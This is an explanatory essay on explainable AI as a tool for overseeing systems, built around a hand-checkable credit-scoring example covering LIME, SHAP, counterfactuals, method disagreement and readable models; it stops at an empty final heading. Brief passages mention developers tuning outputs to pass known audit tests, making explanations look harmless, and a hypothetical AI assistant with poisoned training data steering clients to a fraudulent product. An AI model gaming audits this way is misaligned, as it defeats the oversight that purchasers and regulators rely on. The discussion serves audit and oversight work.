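# Using explanations to oversee AI systems: what developers, purchasers and users can learn from them

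## What explanations are for, and who needs them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable accounts of why a system produces its outputs. Engineers already wanted such explanations in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they were building expert systems, programs that applied stored knowledge to problems in fields such as medicine and geology. They wanted explanations to help them test the programs and win users' trust. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), the programs could print a trace of their reasoning, but developers found the traces hard to read, and experts in those fields did not recognise the reasoning as anything like their own.

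Organisations that build, buy or use AI systems now ask for explanations largely because they are accountable for the results. For their purposes, an explanation is information about why a system produces its outputs, given to someone who has to judge those outputs or act on them.

A lender might buy a credit-scoring model from a vendor that trained it on several years of old loan records and keeps the model and the records on its own computers. The lender's software sends the vendor an applicant's details (income, existing debts, payment history and time in the current job) and receives a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. A loan officer sees the score next to the application and makes a decision, and the applicant is told the decision by letter.

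### How a model can be accurate and still opaque

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The vendor in the example instead collected past loans, recorded which borrowers had repaid, and ran a training algorithm that adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that turn inputs into an output) until the predictions fitted the known results. It then tested the model on loans left out of the training, and repeated the cycle until the error rate was acceptable. None of these steps requires anyone to understand the weights. Because the test only compares predictions with results, a model can pass it without anyone knowing how it makes its predictions.

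A model may also reach its output in a way that people would find strange. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that a model's structure might not match the features a person would use for the same decision, so the model could be hard to interpret even when people inspect it directly. For example, some image classifiers mislabel an object after someone adds noise too faint for people to see, because the noise strongly affects the features the model learned in training.

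Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model a "black box" both when observers cannot access its internals and when they can access them but cannot understand them. Disclosing the internals solves only the first problem. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the extreme example of a developer who prints out every weight in a neural network and every intermediate value it computed. In a strict sense the printout completely accounts for the output, but it is useless for all but the most trivial problems.

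Some AI systems are not opaque, though. A person can read a short decision tree from top to bottom, and the Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) holds that some applications can use a model that is interpretable by design without losing accuracy. It also accepts that some systems raise no concern about explainability, generally because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because they have been well validated. Credit scoring has serious consequences for the people it scores, so the lender cannot use the first reason to dismiss concerns about explainability.

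### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

Writers use these words loosely. Mittelstadt sorts them by the question each one answers. Interpretability concerns how the model works, or how it produced a particular output. Transparency concerns how the people and institutions around the model designed and tested it, and who governs it. Mittelstadt adds traceability, which concerns the records an investigator would need. If a lender has not kept the details it sent to the vendor, it may be impossible to reconstruct the reasons for a refusal afterwards.

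Other authors define these terms differently. The Royal Society uses "transparent" for some level of access to the data or the algorithm, and Preece and colleagues use it for explanations that draw on the model's inner workings. A vendor that promises transparency might therefore mean a governance policy, a data sample or a technical diagram, and a purchaser would do well to ask which.

An explanation can be useful even when no one can understand the whole model, because it need not cover everything. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, such as one applicant's low score. Mittelstadt notes that it can be enough to identify a single critical factor. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. It might show that larger debts lower the score, and lower it more for people on small incomes. Following a model's complete logic is practical only when the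 model is fairly simple. For a complex model, people have to settle for understanding a part or a summary.

A *process explanation* is an account of how the developer designed, trained, tested and governed the system. It can help show whether the system's decisions are justified, which the other two kinds of explanation cannot do. McDermid and colleagues argue that technical methods describe a model without justifying it. Such a method might show that time in the current job weighs heavily in the score. The weight is large because it helped the model make accurate predictions in training, but that doesn't establish whether the lender has a good reason to turn people down on this ground. Answering that question requires examining human decisions about which data to use and which errors to tolerate. British guidance also gives weight to such decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office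 and the Alan Turing Institute, in a scheme that Mittelstadt summarises, list six types of explanation. One gives the rationale for a decision. The other five cover responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact, and mostly concern what people did.

An explanation can also fit the output and still be wrong about its cause. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations are consistent with any given decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports that process. Many methods construct explanations afterwards from the model's observed behaviour, and readers may have no way to tell these from explanations that draw on the decision process itself. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation may sometimes be enough, such as when someone asks why a service robot took an odd route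 around a building. But they want a faithful explanation for correcting faults or establishing compliance, and most of what a lender has to do involves one or the other.

### Who has to decide what

The vendor is the *developer*, the organisation that trains a model or builds the system around it. It has to decide whether the model is fit to release. Explanations help the developer find bugs and see the consequences of trade-offs it has to make, such as between approving people who will default and refusing people who would have repaid.

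The lender is the *purchaser*. It must decide whether to buy the model and, later, whether to keep using it. It cares more about how the model will treat its own customers than about any one score, so it needs global explanations, as well as process explanations that let it check the vendor's account of the testing. EU law calls the vendor the *provider* because it places the system on the market, and the lender the *deployer* because it uses the system.

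The loan officer is the *user* and has the narrower problem of whether to rely on the score for a particular application. The officer needs a local explanation when making that decision. The applicant is the *affected person* and has to decide whether to contest the outcome. The applicant also needs a local explanation, but a different one, because an explanation that convinces the officer the score is sound may contain nothing that would help the applicant overturn the outcome.

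McDermid and colleagues give a longer list that adds regulators, insurers, courts and accident investigators, all of whom may want explanations for their own reasons. The older lists tend to omit the purchaser. McDermid and colleagues include the company that submits a system for approval and the expert who works with it, but have no separate class for the organisation that bought it. Preece and colleagues discuss an insurance company that uses an AI tool to price policies, and they group the company's director, the staff who operate the tool and the clients into a single community of "users". But of these, only the director chose the tool and can drop it.

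The omission matters more as firms buy more of their AI from other companies. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England surveyed firms with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports some of the results in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The sample was small, at about 100 regulated firms. The firms were also describing themselves to their own regulators, so 24% is, if anything, probably too high. The previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that a third of AI uses came from third parties, but it counted all uses and not just the most important ones, so the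 two figures do not establish a trend.

### What each party can see

What developers, purchasers and users can find out for themselves depends on how much access they have to the system. The levels of access below are listed from most to least.

| Level of access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Inspecting and retraining the model; tracing a fault to the examples behind it | The developer |
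| Weights alone | Inspecting and modifying the model, without seeing what it learned from | Organisations that download a model with published weights; some auditors |
| Query access | Sending chosen inputs to the model and reading its outputs | The purchaser; many outside auditors |
| Finished outputs alone | Reading the results of cases that someone else submitted | The user and the affected person |

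Investigators can learn more about a model's errors if they have its training data as well as its weights. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Someone with the weights could work out which parts of the image led to the error, but would want the training examples to learn how the model came to treat those parts as signs of a weapon, and where else it is likely to go wrong. Outside auditors seldom get those examples. Even "white-box" access, the usual name for being able to see inside a model, covers the weights, training procedure and source code but typically not the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

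With query access, the lender can choose the model's inputs, so it can submit the same application twice with one figure changed and compare the scores. A loan officer who sees only finished scores might read hundreds of them and still have to guess what would have changed any one of them.

The purchaser also has some evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, place firms that deploy someone else's model in a middle position, with logs and deployment records but no weights or training data. They call this the most common position in practice. In their invented example, a financial advice firm uses a vendor's AI assistant that begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and replay events on the components it controls, while the vendor can test whether someone poisoned the training data. An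 outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from behaviour, so its conclusion deserves much less confidence.

Documents do not fit neatly on this scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) groups source code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results under "outside-the-box" access. A purchaser who can only query a model may still have a lot of this material, though its usefulness varies. A model card, a short summary of a model, is less informative than full records of training and testing.

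Researchers disagree about how far an auditor can rely on query access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends it as the minimum for any audit, because the answers show how the actual system would behave. It also warns that wider access can expose a company's trade secrets or help attackers. Casper and colleagues consider query access too little for a rigorous audit. Possible inputs vastly outnumber any set of tests, so tests miss unusual failures. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw, and a model can pass a simple statistical check for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for any audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. For the lender, queries are good evidence about the kinds of application it thought to try, but weak evidence about the rest.

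### The chain of oversight

Oversight is the ability to notice that a system is wrong, unlawful or unsafe, and to correct, override or stop it. It works only if somebody notices a fault, understands it well enough to know what should happen instead, and then has the authority and time to act.

An explanation can strengthen the first two links. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when the right information is available and the overseer picks out the signs of trouble and reads them correctly. Explanations can help here by providing information and by helping the overseer interpret it. Intervention depends instead on permission, skill, willingness, and an action that is feasible in the time available. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) draws on moral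 philosophy to reach much the same division. It says an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions, and it presents explainability as a way to improve that knowledge. Someone with knowledge alone can only watch the harm occur, and Sterz and colleagues say the same of a person whose control is only apparent, such as one with a stop button that does not work.

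Suppose the loan officer sees a low score with an explanation that points to a large unpaid debt, and the applicant's papers show that the debt was a clerical error. The explanation has helped the officer find the mistake, but whether the applicant gets the loan now depends on the lender's rules about overriding scores, whether a supervisor is free to approve the exception, and how many files the officer must clear by the evening. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. A clear explanation saves time and gives the officer an argument to take to the supervisor, which may matter a good deal in a workplace that lets officers argue. But the officer still can't override the score if the lender doesn't allow it.

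Explanations may not help with the first two links either. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee real understanding, and that badly designed oversight can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Different people also have the authority to correct different faults. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual obligations. At the lender, the loan officer might do the first, looking mainly to local explanations, a risk team the second, looking mainly to global ones, and a compliance officer the third, looking mainly to process ones, though the match is rough. The loan officer can overrule one score. The risk team can change the score at which the lender refuses a loan, or stop using the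 model for some group of applicants, and the compliance officer can insist that the team do so. None of them can retrain the model. If the fault is in the model, the lender has to work around it, stop using the system, or persuade the vendor to fix it.

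## How explanations of a model's outputs are produced

The lender cannot see the vendor's weights, but it can still produce its own explanations, because many explanation methods only require querying the model. McDermid and colleagues call these methods model-agnostic, since they work on any kind of model, whereas model-specific methods rely on the structure of one kind.

Two popular model-agnostic methods, LIME and SHAP, perform *feature attribution*: they score how much each input contributed to an output. Another approach searches for a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which changes to the input would have changed the output. All of these are easier to follow on a model simple enough to check by hand.

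### A credit model to check by hand

Suppose the vendor's model had only three inputs: the applicant's income in thousands, the debt ratio (the percentage of income that goes toward debts) and the number of years in the current job. It combines them into a number z:

z = −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.03 × debt ratio + 0.4 × years in job

The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into an estimated probability of repayment. The lender approves the loan when z is above 0, which corresponds to a probability above 0.5. One applicant earns 40 thousand, has a debt ratio of 50 per cent and started the job 1 year ago. For this applicant, z is −2 + 2 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −1.1 and the probability is about 0.25, so the lender refuses the loan.

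### LIME

A model that curves and jumps over its whole range may still be close to a straight line near any one input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which runs as follows for the refused applicant:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the applicant's details, such as one with an income of 43 thousand and a debt ratio of 46 per cent.
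2. Send every copy to the model and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the real applicant. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the applicant and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A near copy gets a weight close to 1 and a distant one almost 0.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, so that errors on close copies count for more than errors on distant ones.
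5. Report the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

The fitting step looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(s) × (f(s) − g(s))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, s is an altered copy, π(s) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to cap the number of inputs in g, because people couldn't take in an explanation with hundreds of them. LIME makes the copies by deleting words from text or greying out patches of images. The method takes little compute on small models. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

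If the lender applied LIME to z, it would get back the weights 0.05, −0.03 and 0.4, because z is already a weighted sum. The probability follows a curve, so a weighted sum can only approximate it. Near the applicant, each extra thousand of income raises the probability by about 0.0094. Extending that line to 0.5 would suggest that the applicant needs about 27 thousand more, but the right answer is 22 thousand, because the curve gets steeper as the probability rises toward 0.5. LIME's answer is accurate for small changes and less accurate for larger ones.

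Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will describe the model faithfully if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A purchaser whose vendor supplies LIME explanations could reasonably ask for that measurement.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a model's output among its inputs and named the method SHAP.

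SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output for some comparison group. It then fills in the applicant's real details one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. When inputs interact, the size of each step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all the orders. For an input i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

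M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, the empty set and the set of two inputs each have a weight of 1/3, and each set of one input has a weight of 1/6.

Suppose the vendor's model also subtracted one point from z for anyone with both a low income and heavy debts, and the comparison group had neither. Whichever input SHAP added second would trigger the penalty, so averaging over both orders would assign half a point to each.

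Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The contributions and the base value add up to the model's output. A missing input has a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input's effect on the output increases or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, that input's contribution does not fall.

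If the inputs are independent, the formula for a weighted sum like z reduces to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison average. The average applicant in the example earns 50 thousand, has a debt ratio of 35 per cent and has been in the job for 4 years, which gives a z of 1.05. The table also shows a comparison with someone who earns 60 thousand, has a debt ratio of 20 per cent and has been in the job for 1 year.

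| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Contribution | Recent job starter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 60 | −1.0 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 50 | 35 | −0.45 | 20 | −0.9 |
| Years in job | 1 | 4 | −1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| z | −1.1 | 1.05 | −2.15 in total | 0.8 | −1.9 in total |

Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's main problem is a short time in the job, but compared with the recent job starter, it is income, and time in the job contributes nothing. Neither attribution is wrong. The applicant, the model and the score are the same, but each attribution explains the gap from a different comparison. If the comparison were someone who earned 30 thousand, the applicant's income of 40 thousand would count in their favour, at +0.5. A loan officer who reads "main reason: time in job" therefore needs to know who the applicant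 was compared with, and the lender should keep that information with the explanation.

Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computation, since each extra input doubles the number of sets, and 20 inputs give more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula. Like many approximations, it usually treats the inputs as independent and fills in unknown ones with other people's values. That can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years in the same job, and the explanation then partly reflects how the model handles cases that will never occur.

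### Counterfactual search

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn this around by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. They look for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the applicant wants and d measures how far x′ is from the applicant's real details x. The first term pulls the search toward the wanted output and the second keeps it near the applicant. The search starts with a modest λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. Runs from different starting points may end in different places, which gives the applicant several options.

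In the worked example, z has to rise by 1.1. Changing one input at a time, that takes 22 thousand more income, about 37 points less debt or 2.75 more years in the job. (Strictly, each change needs to be a shade larger, because approval requires a z above 0.)

The lender's method of comparing thousands with percentage points and years determines which of these changes is smallest. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies between people, and add up the results. If the typical variation is 12 thousand, 10 points and 2 years, the three changes come to about 1.8, 3.7 and 1.4, so the search selects waiting. If incomes in the lender's data typically varied by 25 thousand, the income change would come to only 0.9, and the search would select earning more.

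Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the search changed the grade averages far too much, in one case from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the scaled distance, it kept the grade averages the same and changed the exam scores. It also produced fractional values for race until the researchers restricted it to the two categories in the data. After that, the counterfactuals for both black students in their published examples included being white, which revealed a dependence on race that would have been hard to see from the network's 941 weights.

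The method also assumes that one input can change while the others stay the same. The refused applicant might well have to change jobs to earn more, which would reset the years in the job to 0 and take another 0.4 off z. The applicant would then need to earn 30 thousand more, not 22 thousand. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal links because accurate causal models are hard to build and an applicant checking the record for mistakes doesn't need one. That defence is fair when the purpose is to find a wrong figure, but weaker when the lender presents the counterfactual as advice. Even a counterfactual that works as advice may give the applicant no grounds for appeal.

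Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, identify five types of counterfactual and find that nearly all existing tools produce the same type, which describes a change that would reverse this decision if everything else stayed the same. They also prove that some desirable properties cannot be combined. For example, no method can always find a set of new values and also guarantee that those values would reverse the decision whatever the other inputs were. An applicant who reads that 22 thousand more would have been enough should not expect this to hold after taking on new debts.

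### Examples and global summaries

An example-based method explains an output by pointing to other cases. It might show a loan officer past applicants whom the model treated the same way, and whether they repaid. This can feel natural to officers, who are used to comparing files, but they have to work out for themselves which similarities affected the model's output.

Developers often build global explanations out of local ones. They can compute SHAP values for thousands of applicants and average their sizes, ignoring their signs, to rank the inputs by overall importance. The ranking shows which inputs matter most but not whether they help or hurt the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues instead choose a small set of cases whose LIME explanations together cover the most important inputs, so that a person can get a sense of the model from a few cases. Global counterfactuals are rarer. Amgoud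 and Cooper define one kind as a feature shared by every case with a given outcome, and note that an outcome may have none. The worked example has no such feature, because the lender could refuse people with almost any income, almost any debt ratio or almost any time in the job.

### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is easy to check in the worked example because the formula is known. With a real model, the lender has only the explanation and the outputs. It can at least check stability, which is whether the explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Stability does not establish faithfulness, because a method that always gave income as the reason would be perfectly stable but usually wrong.

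LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because distant copies get little weight. But later, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME explanations have several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, treats instability across runs as an established weakness. The lender can easily test for this by running the explanation several times and checking whether the top reason changes.

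Data preparation can also affect the explanation. Many lenders sort ages or incomes into bands before they score an application. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that banding can shift SHAP values even when the trained model stays the same. It warns that someone who reads an explanation cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact.

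Explanations also depend on the kind of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP attributions differed between kinds of model even when the models' predictions matched. Two vendors could therefore sell the lender products that approve the same applicants but give them different reasons. Each explanation might be faithful to its own model, but neither would then be a reliable guide to why people in general fail to repay.

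### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

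The researchers turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the number of inputs that appear in the top k of both explanations, divided by k. In the worked example, the top two inputs are time in job and income when the comparison is the average applicant, and income and debt ratio when it is the recent job starter. Income is the only match, so feature agreement is 1/2. Rank agreement counts a match only if the input has the same position in both explanations, so here it is 0.

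Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because it has 20 inputs and the COMPAS data has only 7. They disagreed even more on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of about zero.

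In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP about two thirds of the time when it was one of the options. The study was small, and about half the participants were academics, but it suggests that even specialists have no good way to settle these conflicts, and a loan officer would probably do no better.

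*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods often disagree because they compute different things, so a disagreement need not mean that either is wrong. In the worked example, LIME gives time in job the largest coefficient, 0.4, while SHAP gives it zero when the recent job starter is the comparison. Both are right, because LIME measures how fast z changes with each input, while SHAP measures how much of a particular gap each input accounts for. The paper recommends checking that the methods explain the same output with the same inputs, use the same comparison data, and have enough samples. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is a real conflict. A lender's staff cannot make these checks if they see only a list of reasons without these settings.

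Agreement between explanation methods is useful evidence, though not proof. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a sign that a result does not come from the quirks of one technique. The paper compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on data that included the German loans, and found that they sometimes differed even on whether an input helped or hurt. However, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gave developers a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree, so a purchaser would want to know whether the vendor had done this. More generally, research that Krishna and colleagues review has shown that whoever controls a model can make its explanations look harmless.

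### What attributions cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed can be no better than guessing. People often read attributions this way. If income has a large negative contribution, for example, they may conclude that earning more would help.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison group. *Linearity* means that, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks, have both properties.

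The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes values outside that neighbourhood. A single training example outside it can be enough. The second is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way near the applicant and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

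Under these assumptions, for any contribution and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both. For example, SHAP could assign income a contribution of −0.5 in two models, even if slightly increasing this applicant's income would raise the score in one and lower it in the other. This can happen because SHAP compares the applicant with people whose data may be very different, so the model's behaviour for those people can cancel out its behaviour near the applicant. Someone who sees only the contribution cannot tell the two models apart. Any test based on the contribution alone has a worst-case specificity (the chance of correctly ruling a behaviour out) of at most 1 minus its worst-case sensitivity (the chance of correctly detecting it), which is no better than random guessing.

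The worked example avoids this problem because its z is linear. The applicant earns 10 thousand less than average and income contributes −0.5, so dividing the contribution by the income difference gives the weight of 0.05, which is the same at every input. If the model is curved, the same division gives a number that might not describe how the model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary models have the same problem, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They checked whether explanations could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of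 the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. SHAP does correctly divide up the gap between one output and an average, but it is a mistake to use that division to predict the effect of changing an input.

The remedy is to test the change directly by raising the income and querying the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough queries can make such tests as reliable as anyone likes, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several inputs change together. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries catch over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That many queries is practical for a credit model unless the vendor charges a lot for each one.

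In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit, which concerns rankings of closely related inputs, such as income and a debt ratio calculated from it. Training on such data can produce two equally accurate models, one of which relies more on income and the other more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. A stable ranking that doesn't allow ties will therefore be wrong about one of the models. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

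The researchers also found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they think the true share is higher. In their credit example, a developer retrains the same model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. SHAP can name income as the top reason about half the time and debt ratio the other half. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values, which brings reversals below 1% but reports a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. The vendor could do this but the lender could not, and the lender may notice the problem only when an update changes the reasons on its refusal letters.

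The effect is probably weaker for inputs that clearly matter more than the others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared input rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept fairly stable positions, while the middle ones shifted. Another option is to group related inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions from single inputs cannot describe even some very simple functions of correlated inputs, but that contributions from groups of inputs can. The lender might then report "income and debts together" as one reason, which is less specific but more likely to stay the same after the next update.

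### Models simple enough to read

Many of these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use a model people can read directly whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life. An explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

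A simple model can closely match a system's outputs and still mislead people about how the system produces them. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS whether or not COMPAS uses race.

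Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. The simpler model predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The long COMPAS questionnaire also leaves more room for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake.

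The algorithm that found the three rules minimises the share of training cases the rules get wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. LIME makes a similar trade-off between fit and simplicity, but it simplifies only the description of the model, while Rudin's approach simplifies the model that makes the decision.

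Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tables of data. Several use the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input, sometimes adds a few for pairs of inputs, and sums the results. A person can inspect every curve. These comparisons report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 40 datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found an average AUC of 0.919 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.917 for two leading methods that combine many decision trees, though its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. For heart disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found the explainable boosting machine statistically equivalent to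 nearly every alternative. The machine also scored about 88,000 people in 0.1 seconds, while one large neural network took 19 minutes.

The results are less clear for credit. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the advantage of tree-based models over logistic regression, the type of model in the worked example, as "material but not overwhelming". Some readable models are more accurate than logistic regression, so this comparison may overstate how much accuracy a lender loses by choosing a readable model. However, even a small drop in accuracy could lose a lender with a large loan book a significant amount of money.

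*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) answers Rudin more directly. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, a readable model that adds up curves had 0.900, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP values had 0.895. The paper concludes that an organisation can keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the readable one would have shown. This is a good argument that SHAP values capture most of the useful pattern in the data, but it doesn't answer Rudin's complaint about faithfulness, because a summary can predict well overall and still give a particular applicant the wrong reason.

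Readable models also take more work to build. Rudin accepts that finding the best small set of rules is a hard computing problem and that many organisations lack the staff to do it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that the ones designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed decision. Vendors might disagree, because a customer who can read the whole model has little reason to pay for each score.

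Rudin therefore considers legal requirements. One would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates a version that requires the deployer to prove that no such model exists, which few purchasers could do for a model they did not train. Rudin's milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A lender can ask its vendor for that comparison even without such a law.

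The case is much harder to make for images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a short list of rules can do little with them. Rudin acknowledges that neural networks brought major gains in image recognition and that it is harder to say what a readable image model would be, but maintains that some kinds of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. No model that a person could read from start to finish comes close to a large neural network at summarising a document or answering questions about it. If the vendor's system also reads bank statements or letters from employers, it will need such a network to do so. The vendor could still limit the network to extracting figures and use a readable formula for the scoring. An officer who compared the extracted figures with the documents would then have a chance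 of spotting a mistake.

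## Combining several explanations of one system

Even a formula that anyone can read doesn't answer most of the lender's questions. The credit model in the worked example has three weights and a constant, so an applicant could check the arithmetic with a calculator. But the formula doesn't show whether the vendor fitted it to loans like the lender's, whether a clerk entered the right income, whether the score is wrong more often for some groups of people, or whom a refused applicant can ask for a review. Evidence that answers one of these questions usually doesn't help much with the others.

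*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that many relied on coarse notions of explanation, partly because there is no agreement on what makes an explanation valid. A lender following such a policy could attach SHAP values to every loan refusal and believe it had done enough.

A more useful approach is to build an *explanation set*, which contains all the explanations an organisation holds for one system, each supporting a stated claim about that system.

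### Six types of explanation

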